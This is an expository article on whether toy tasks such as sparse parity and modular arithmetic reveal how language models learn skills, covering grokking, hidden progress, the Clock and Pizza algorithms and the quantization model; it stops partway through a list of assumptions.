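# Do toy tasks show how language models acquire skills?

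## What a toy task is, and what it could tell us about a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text and code to predict how a text continues. Developers call the long first phase of this learning pretraining. After it, a model can translate, add numbers and recall facts, although nobody programmed these abilities into it. It is hard to observe how and when they form, so many researchers study learning on toy tasks, which are artificial problems whose rule, data distribution and component skills the experimenter knows exactly. In sparse parity, for instance, a network sees long random strings of bits and has to say whether a few fixed but unknown positions hold an odd number of ones. Small networks often master such tasks abruptly after a long stretch without visible progress, and sometimes long after they have fitted every training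 example, a delay researchers call grokking. How far these findings apply to the pretraining of language models is unsettled. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, point out that much of the theory of how networks learn one thing after another comes from simplified settings.

### Training, and how to watch it

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Some models fill in masked tokens instead.) Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, write it as

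$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$.

In the sentence "Ana had 17 plums and bought 25 more, so now she has 42", a model needs only English grammar to put most of the probability on a few verbs after "so now she". Grammar helps little after "has", where only a model that can add, and carry the one, will favour 42. The loss on that token is about 4.6 if the model gives 42 a probability of 0.01, but falls to about 0.1 if it has learned to add and gives 42 a probability of 0.9.

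Aggregate loss is the average over all the data. Suppose one token in ten thousand requires carrying. Then learning to carry, however suddenly, lowers the aggregate loss by only 0.00045, which is too little to see on a curve that starts near 10.8 for a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens. As Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, thousands of these sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Whether this is what produces the smooth curves of real models is an empirical question.

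A skill here is an ability defined by a set of examples that need it. Carrying counts as one because an experimenter can collect the sums that need a carry and test the model on those alone. Liu and colleagues drew up such sets by hand for 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain the simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They do not claim that the model computes in these units. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time, then looked for what each group had in common. A list drawn up by hand may leave out skills that the model has, and grouping by time may merge two skills that the model happens to learn at the same time.

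A breakthrough is a sharp improvement on some set of examples within a short stretch of one training run, and learning is stagewise when it proceeds by one breakthrough after another. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a breakthrough by acceleration. At each point in training, they compare the change over the next stretch with the change over the stretch just before, and they take the point where the difference is greatest. Emergence with scale is the appearance of an ability in larger models that smaller ones lack. It differs from a breakthrough because an ability could appear only in large models and still grow gradually within each of them.

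Researchers need checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, to see a breakthrough. Those who study models trained by others can use only the checkpoints the developers published. Liu and colleagues sampled about twenty per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and Li and colleagues took ten, evenly spaced, from an open model with 7 billion parameters. With gaps that wide, a change that looks abrupt may have taken billions of tokens, and researchers can date a real jump only to the interval between two checkpoints.

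Training results also depend on chance. A training run starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. The same program produces a different network with another seed, so a pattern seen in one run may be an accident of that run. Researchers can check by repeating the training with other seeds, which takes much less computation for small networks than for large ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

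### Why researchers turn to toy tasks

The most obvious reason to use toy tasks is cost. A pretraining run may cost millions of dollars, as Liu and colleagues note, but an experimenter can train a small network on an artificial task hundreds of times, changing one thing each time, such as the width of the network, the number of examples, the learning rate, or the difficulty of the rule.

Toy tasks are also useful because their data is easier to characterize. A large network is in principle as observable as a small one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that anyone who runs the training can record every weight, internal signal and loss value. They attribute the difficulty of understanding a large network to complexity, partly in the data, which researchers can inspect line by line and still cannot characterize simply. In three-digit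 addition, an experimenter knows which sums need a carry, but no one has a comparable inventory of what it takes to predict web text.

Simon and colleagues compare simplified settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve and have taught physicists what to look for in more complicated systems. One of their examples is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another and leaves out the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. Under special assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, its entire course of learning can be solved exactly. In that solution, the network learns the components of the task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Toy tasks simplify the data rather than the network, but the reasoning is the same, and many studies simplify both.

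Simplifying can also remove what researchers want to study. Another solvable case in the same work replaces a network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. The network's internal features then no longer adapt to the data, and the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

### Internal and external validity

Methodologists have long had names for this problem. Campbell and Stanley separated two questions about any experiment in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), drawing on a 1957 paper by Campbell. Internal validity is about whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity is about which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley considered internal validity the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and thought the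 question of external validity could never be fully answered. They also warned that features which strengthen one may weaken the other.

The same features that give toy tasks strong internal validity leave their external validity in doubt. Laboratory biology also has this trade-off. In *External validity in translational biomedicine*, Dirnagl, Bannach-Brown and McCann (2021) describe how standard cages, diets and strains reduce the variation in an experiment but also make its result specific to those conditions. They still defend tight control in basic research, which aims to understand mechanisms, but they put external validity first in decisions about treating patients.

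Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) report in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* that about 500 treatments had improved the outcome of stroke in animals, but only aspirin and very early treatment with a clot-dissolving drug had proved effective in patients. Some of the reasons are mundane, such as how soon treatment starts. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, cite the drug tirilazad, which worked in animals that received it within ten minutes of the stroke but failed in trials where patients received it within five hours.

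Some failures of this kind have causes other than poor external validity. Van der Worp and colleagues also blame animal studies without randomization or blinding, clinical trials too small to detect an effect, and negative results that were never published. In some cases there may have been little or no effect to carry over. The same can happen with a toy task if the experimenter runs only one seed.

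Sometimes researchers find which difference caused a mismatch and remove it. *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* (Fiege and Langlois, 2022) describes an immune drug that multiplied inflammation-damping cells in germ-protected laboratory rats but set off a dangerous immune reaction in people. In mice with the natural microbes of wild mice, as in people, the drug did not multiply these cells, and inflammatory signals rose.

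The overall record of animal experiments looks good if one counts how often effects point the same way in patients, and bad if one counts how many therapies are approved. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed therapies for at least ten years after the first animal experiment. Positive results in animals and in patients agreed 86% of the time. Half of the therapies reached some study in humans, but only 5% reached approval.

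### Four kinds of finding

For toy tasks, too, the answer depends on whether we expect a phenomenon, a mechanism, a quantitative law or a method to carry over to a language model. Any of these can carry over without the others.

A phenomenon is an observed pattern, such as skills arriving in steps. It carries over if language models show the same pattern, even if the cause is different. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga give a medical parallel in which a genetically altered mouse shows some characteristics of motor neurone disease, though not necessarily because of the same process. Similarly, accuracy on a toy task might jump because a circuit (the parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation) has just formed, while a language model's accuracy might jump because the scoring gives credit only for complete answers.

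A mechanism carries over from a toy task if the small network and the language model learn the same computation. This can happen even when the phenomenon doesn't carry over. For example, both networks might learn to add by carrying digits, but the small one might learn it suddenly and the language model gradually, because the language model's training text includes many easier sums and partly explained ones. Researchers have to look inside both networks to find out whether the mechanisms are the same, because learning curves can't show this.

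A quantitative law gives an order, a time or an exponent. Liu and colleagues state one such law as a hypothesis. Let $t^*$ be the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passes a fixed threshold; then for every composite task and each of its components,

$$t^*_{\text{component}} \le t^*_{\text{composite}}$$

Two settings can share a law only in part. Skills may arrive in the same order in both while the times differ by a factor of a thousand, and a power law may keep its form but have a different exponent. A law also doesn't need a known mechanism behind it. Simon and colleagues compare the simple regularities of deep learning to Kepler's and Hooke's laws, which describe a relation without explaining it.

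A method is a measuring tool or a training technique that works on both toy tasks and language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested their way of finding hidden breakthroughs on three-digit addition, where they could check whether it identified the skill of carrying, and then applied it to English. One training technique is pre-pretraining, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) defines as a phase of training on synthetic data before conventional training. The data may be strings of nested brackets, or exercises in copying and sorting, and researchers hope that training on it first helps the network learn language. This could succeed even if the network learned brackets suddenly and English gradually, because a method is judged by whether it works on the language model. Similar learning in the two settings is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

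### How the two settings differ

The contrasts in data and tasks in the table below are based on Li and colleagues' account of how pretraining differs from earlier grokking experiments.

| | Typical toy task | Pretraining of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A small set of examples, repeated hundreds or thousands of times | Web-scale text, most of it seen about once |
| Tasks | One narrow task, in clean data of a single format | Very many at once, in mixed, noisy and uneven text |
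| Answers | All or nothing | Partial credit for every shift of probability towards the right token |
| Skills | Known in advance | Unknown; researchers must define or discover them |

These differences are typical, but some toy experiments try to narrow them by drawing fresh examples at every step or by combining many small tasks.

Repetition matters most for grokking, which can only happen after a network has fitted its training examples but still fails on new ones. In a single pass through the data, performance on training examples is harder to separate from performance on new ones. Li and colleagues observe that the loss may level off before the model reaches the later data, so a low loss on that data cannot come from memorizing it.

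The number of tasks matters for the order and timing in which a network learns skills. A network trained on a single task can use all its capacity for that task, but in natural text, a skill needed for only one token in ten thousand has to share the network with skills needed for every sentence.

This difference in answers affects whether learning looks sudden. Suppose a parity task depends on three bits and the network has found two of them. Its answers are still no better than chance, because the third bit flips the result half the time. A language model completing "The capital of Peru is" predicts better once it expects the name of a city, and better still once it expects a city in South America, long before it favours Lima. But researchers can still make answers all-or-nothing by the way they score them. Liu and colleagues score their tasks by exact match, so a nearly correct word counts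 as a failure.

Not knowing which skills a language model is learning makes everything else about its learning harder to check. If accuracy on a parity task stays at 50%, the experimenter knows which bits the network still has to find. But a language model's accuracy on a set of questions may rise slowly either because the model is learning one skill gradually or because the questions test a dozen skills, each learned suddenly at different times.

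## Sparse parity and modular arithmetic: experiments on a single task

Much of what researchers believe about sudden learning in small networks comes from two tasks, sparse parity and modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, a network has to fill in the missing entries of an addition or division table. Each task has a single rule, so an experimenter who knows the rule can look for signs of it inside the network while the loss is still flat.

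### Why part of a parity is worth nothing

In an $(n,k)$ sparse parity task, each input is a string of $n$ bits, and only $k$ of them affect the answer, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The answer is 1 if those $k$ bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

Take $n=5$ and $k=3$, and let the relevant positions be 1, 2 and 4. Suppose a learner has found positions 1 and 2 and answers with the parity of those two bits. Only bits 1, 2 and 4 affect whether the answer is right, so the eight combinations of those bits cover every possible string.

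| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 4 | Right answer | Parity of bits 1 and 2 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Random guessing would also get four out of eight right on average. Adding a wrong third position doesn't raise the score. The parity of bits 1, 2 and 5 is correct when bits 4 and 5 are equal, which is half the time. The score therefore doesn't show that a learner is close to the right answer.

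This holds for every size of the task. Write each 0 as $+1$ and each 1 as $-1$, so that the parity of a set of positions $S$ becomes a product, $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. If the true set is $S$ and the learner guesses $S'$, the average agreement over all strings is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\right]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S'=S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the two products cancels every bit they share and leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of the sets. That product is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, unless no bits are left.

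The hard part of the task is searching for the right set, not getting enough data. With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a few dozen examples are enough in principle. But theorists have shown that a method that learns only from slightly noisy averages over the data, as gradient training does, needs a number of computational steps that grows roughly as $n^k$.

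### The plateau and the drop

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary training comes to that limit. They used the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They drew fresh examples at every step, which largely ruled out memorization.

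Their fifteen main configurations included two-layer networks between 10 and 1,000 neurons wide, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped responses, and a network that multiplies several weighted sums. They combined these with strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, parities of two, three and four bits, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three ways of setting the initial weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more and a different optimizer.

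In nearly all of these networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly. The exceptions were two of the wider networks whose neurons raise their input to the $k$th power, where the error fell steadily from the start. The plateau is therefore common in sparse parity, but whether it occurs also depends on the network.

Training time grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, with a small constant $\alpha$ that depended on the network. If $\alpha$ were 1, doubling the length of the string would multiply training time by 4 for a two-bit parity and by 16 for a four-bit one. This law held only for small tasks, and training time grew faster on longer strings.

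Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that the weights do not simply wander at random during the plateau until they find the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million training runs, none finished much sooner than was typical. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples finished at similar times. Widening the network would amount to running more searches in parallel, yet it stopped helping beyond a certain width.

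### A faint signal in the gradient

Barak and colleagues argue that the gradient distinguishes the relevant bits from the others right from the start. Their simplest example is a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. Its loss is minus the output times the right answer (written as $+1$ or $-1$), and the average gradient for weight $i$ is

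$$g_i=-\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\;x_i\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge 0\right]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if at least half of the bits are $+1$, and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a majority vote. Because $x_i^2=1$, multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if the bit is relevant, leaving $k-1$ bits, and adds it if the bit is irrelevant, giving $k+1$ bits. The gradient for a weight therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with a product of $k-1$ or $k+1$ bits, and these two correlations differ in size.

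With five bits, two of them relevant, the product for a relevant weight contains a single bit. That bit decides the majority vote of the five only when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, so its correlation with the vote is 3/8. The factor runs from 0 to 1 instead of from $-1$ to 1, which halves the correlation's contribution and makes the gradient $-3/16$. For an irrelevant weight, the product contains three bits and the gradient is $+1/16$. The first step of training therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three, even though a single neuron of this kind cannot compute the parity.

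Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap because the correlations are the coefficients from breaking a function down into parities, as Fourier analysis breaks a sound down into pure tones. For the majority vote, the gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. The random error in an average over $m$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples for the error to fall below the gap. Learning therefore takes a long time, and it takes longer when more bits matter.

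It remains to explain why accuracy stays flat while the relevant weights grow. Barak and colleagues show this exactly for an idealized network that divides the input into $k$ blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the sums. The average gradient then moves only the relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With $k=3$ and all three relevant weights equal to $w$,

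$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2,$$

so every doubling of $w$ takes half as long as the one before. Until the relevant weights are large, the many irrelevant ones drown them out in the network's answer. For parities of three or more bits, Barak and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, such a network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks is narrower. It requires a special choice of initial weights and batches of about $n^k$ examples, which are large enough for the relevant bits to stand out after one step. In the experiments, networks learned from batches as small as one example, which the proof does not cover. For evidence of hidden progress in these networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually through the plateau, unlike in a network trained on noise.

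### Generalizing long after fitting

In these experiments the network kept receiving new strings. When Barak and colleagues instead trained networks on a small fixed set of strings, some showed grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues had discovered in modular arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022).

Arithmetic modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, as a clock does with hours. Modulo 5, for example, $3+4=2$. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete equations such as $a \circ b = c$, where $\circ$ stands for addition, division or another operation. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the number 12 only from the equations that contained it. They trained it on some of the equations and tested it on the rest.

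The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half of the equations for training. The network answered almost all of the training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. It answered hardly any of the others correctly until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master them. Power and colleagues chose the settings to make the delay conspicuous. Such a long delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the accuracy curves for training and held-out equations moved closer together.

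The delay was very sensitive to the amount of data. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. For some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

### Addition by rotation

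To find out what happens during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It had a single layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At every step, training also shrank all the weights slightly towards zero, a common technique called weight decay. The network soon fitted its training pairs but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

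Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It first turns each number $a$ into the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the network finally computes a score:

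$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc.$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For prime $p$, this happens exactly when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, that is, when $c$ is the right answer.

Take $3+4$ modulo 5, with $k=1$, so that each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. The number 3 becomes 216°, with cosine $-0.809$ and sine $-0.588$. The number 4 becomes 288°, with cosine $0.309$ and sine $-0.951$. The identities give

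$$\cos w(3+4)=(-0.809)(0.309)-(-0.588)(-0.951)=-0.809,$$
$$\sin w(3+4)=(-0.588)(0.309)+(-0.809)(-0.951)=0.588.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of the number 2 on the circle. The candidates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score $-0.809$, $0.309$, $1$, $0.309$ and $-0.809$, so 2 scores highest.

With 113 numbers, a single circle separates the candidates poorly. At frequency $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores $-0.990$, so adding the two scores makes it easy to rule out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail added up the scores from five such frequencies. Deleting any one of these key frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other seeds learned the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

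### Three phases behind a flat test loss

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They split the network's scores into waves over all pairs $(a,b)$ and defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only a constant and the waves $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ at the key frequencies. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only those waves. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies, so deleting a few barely affects them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network relies on rotation even for pairs it was trained on.

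| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

So for about 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing its memorized answers with a general method while training and test loss both stayed flat. Test performance improved suddenly after the circuit had formed, as the network lost what it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which favours the completed circuit because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorization requires. The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

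*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how networks work internally, reports that a related theory has passed a stronger test. In 2023, Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one. They used this theory to predict two effects, which they then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on a smaller set of examples. The other was "semi-grokking", in which late generalization is only partial.

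### The conditions for grokking

Whether a network groks depends first on how much data it trains on, both as a fraction of the possible examples and in total. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more the network generalized at once, and with 20% or less it did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. They also trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 401, which is more than twelve times as many examples as 30% modulo 113, and the network generalized immediately at every strength of weight decay they tried.

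The same researchers trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh random sums at every training step. Training and test loss coincided, so there was no grokking, but the network still learned the digits of the answer separately and abruptly. The average loss did not show one of these abrupt improvements because it overlapped with the end of another. When the researchers limited training to 700 sums, a gap between training and test loss appeared. Limited data therefore explains the delay in generalization but not the abruptness of learning.

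Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain why a network needs a minimum amount of data to get unseen sums right. In their simplified network, each number has a learned list of coordinates (its embedding), and the network adds two embeddings before decoding the result. Suppose it has learned that $6+8=14$. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also answer $5+9$ correctly without having seen it. Training pushes any two sums in the training data with equal results towards the same point. With enough of these pairs, the only arrangement in which every pair matches puts the numbers at equal distances along a line, and the network then gets every unseen sum right. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory puts the threshold at about 40% of the sums, and experiments agreed. The theory also predicts that learning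 slows down near the threshold, though it matched the measured times only roughly.

These researchers then varied the learning rate and the weight decay and sorted the runs into four outcomes. They called it comprehension if the network reached 90% accuracy on new examples less than 1,000 steps after reaching 90% on the training set, and grokking if the gap was longer. In memorization, the network reached 90% only on the training set within 100,000 steps, and in confusion, it reached 90% on neither set. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between comprehension and memorization, which led them to regard it as a symptom of poor tuning. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, randomly switching off parts of the network during training cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay.

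The evidence on weight decay is more mixed than the three-phase account suggests. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another technique that discourages overfitting, and slower grokking when they weakened it. For arithmetic modulo 53, the network generalized only when they made weight decay five times as strong. Yet the network that Power and colleagues trained on division for a million steps generalized without weight decay. Length of training may explain part of the discrepancy, since that network had barely begun to generalize at 100,000 steps, and the standard runs of Nanda and colleagues stopped at 40,000. Nanda and colleagues also speculate that instabilities in some optimizers have a similar effect to weight decay.

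The size of a network's initial weights also affects when it generalizes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss was typically high for small weights and low for all larger ones (an L shape), while test loss was low only at intermediate sizes (a U shape). A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately but generalize badly until its weights shrink. Using this result, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

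Grokking can occur on natural data under special settings, but this does not show that it occurs there in ordinary training. Delayed generalization also does not always indicate a hidden circuit like the one for modular addition. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggest it may arise in any model that balances errors against complexity as it searches for a solution.

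In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied the role of model size by training two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table for various primes, with ten seeds each. They estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Modulo 113, the training set has 6,328 equations with about 6.8 bits per answer, so a network of roughly 55,000 parameters should have just enough room to memorize it. Many networks above the estimated size generalized without any delay, so being large enough to memorize the training set does not seem to be sufficient for grokking.

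Song and Ye therefore compared two times. The memorization time is the number of epochs a network takes to fit an equally large set of random answers, which follow no rule. The generalization time is the number of epochs it takes to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems. The smallest networks learned neither the training set nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized faster than they could memorize, and so showed no delay. As networks grew further, memorization time fell more steeply than generalization time, and beyond some size memorizing came first. Ranking ten primes by the network size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking became consistent, meaning that all ten seeds showed a delay (correlation 0.988). However, consistent grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing point.

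Song and Ye also fitted formulas to both times and extrapolated them to larger primes. The formulas predicted that no network, whatever its size, would grok consistently on primes above about 168. Consistent grokking did stop, but at a larger prime than predicted. It still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. The gap between predicted and actual onset also changed with the training settings, so the formulas need to be refitted for each setting. Too few runs gave a clear onset to draw any conclusion about initial weights or depth. Even with the training method held constant, grokking on this one task depends jointly on the size of the network and the size of the table.

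### More than one way to add

Among the networks they trained with weight decay, Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm in every one that generalized. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm for the same task. The rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock, has to multiply cosines and sines. A transformer can do this through attention, the component that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned attention with a constant, which makes multiplication much harder, and the network still learned to add perfectly.

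This network used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both sums equal 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line nearest to the midpoint, which is equivalent to picking a pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, but no multiplication.

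The method breaks down when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, though the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. This weakness leaves a trace in the scores of the two algorithms:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$
$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Zhong and colleagues looked for it in a network with constant attention trained on addition modulo 59. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network compensated for the weakness by using several circles at once. It answered 33% of the sums correctly with one circle and 91% with three.

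Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with more learned attention used the Clock and those with less used the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to produce the Clock. Some networks appeared to use a blend of the Clock and the Pizza.

Most networks did not recognizably use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that met the strict criterion for a circle, compared with 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. Perfect accuracy on modular addition is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm a network has learned, and neither are circular embeddings, since the Clock and the Pizza both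 have them. Trigonometric features in a language model may likewise be compatible with more than one algorithm.

### Progress measured in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss only because they already knew the solution. Both measures require the key frequencies, which they read off the finished network and then applied to its earlier checkpoints. The frequencies differ between seeds, so those from one run can't be reused for another. They also tried deleting each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the highest excluded loss. This gave similar curves without requiring the key frequencies, but a researcher would still need to know that the solution consists of waves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes working backwards from the finished mechanism as the usual way to build a progress measure.

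Barak and colleagues measured progress on parity by the largest change in any weight, which can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. But they chose this measure because their analysis of parity had shown that early weight changes approximate the gradient that singles out those bits. That analysis does not guarantee that the measure would track progress on a task with a different structure.

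The evidence that the circuit for modular addition forms before test accuracy rises is still good in hindsight, because the earlier checkpoints contain the circuit and deleting its frequencies damages performance. Relying on hindsight does limit forecasting, however. All five standard runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup then came at different times in each, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

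The experiments show that a small network learning a single rule can make steady, measurable progress towards a known solution while its loss stays flat. They provide no general way to detect such progress when the solution is unknown. Because each network had only one task, they also cannot show how skills of different frequency compete within the same network. Researchers train networks on mixtures of parities to study this.

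## Mixtures of parities and the theory that skills come in discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) mixed hundreds of parities in one training set, some far more common than others, to study a puzzle about language models in a simple setting. As developers add parameters or data, aggregate loss falls smoothly along a power law, so every tenfold increase shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. Yet particular abilities seem to appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of very many abrupt steps.

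### Hundreds of parities in one network

Each input in multitask sparse parity consists of one control bit per task, followed by a string of random task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it identifies the task. Each task has its own fixed set of positions in the string, and the answer is the parity of the bits at those positions.

Suppose that task 1 depends on positions 1 and 3, and task 2 on positions 2 and 5. If the task bits are 01101, the answer to task 1 is 1, because positions 1 and 3 hold a single 1. The answer to task 2 for the same bits is 0, because positions 2 and 5 hold two 1s.

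Michaud and colleagues used 500 tasks, each depending on three of 100 task bits. The most common task came up about 25 times as often as the tenth and 630 times as often as the hundredth. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and in separate experiments varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns a single parity. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss declined smoothly. Networks that were larger or had more training data learned more tasks, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the initial weights influence which tasks a network learns.

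### The quantization model

The theory that Michaud and colleagues built around this experiment makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a list of indivisible skills, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network or more training adds further quanta from the same list.
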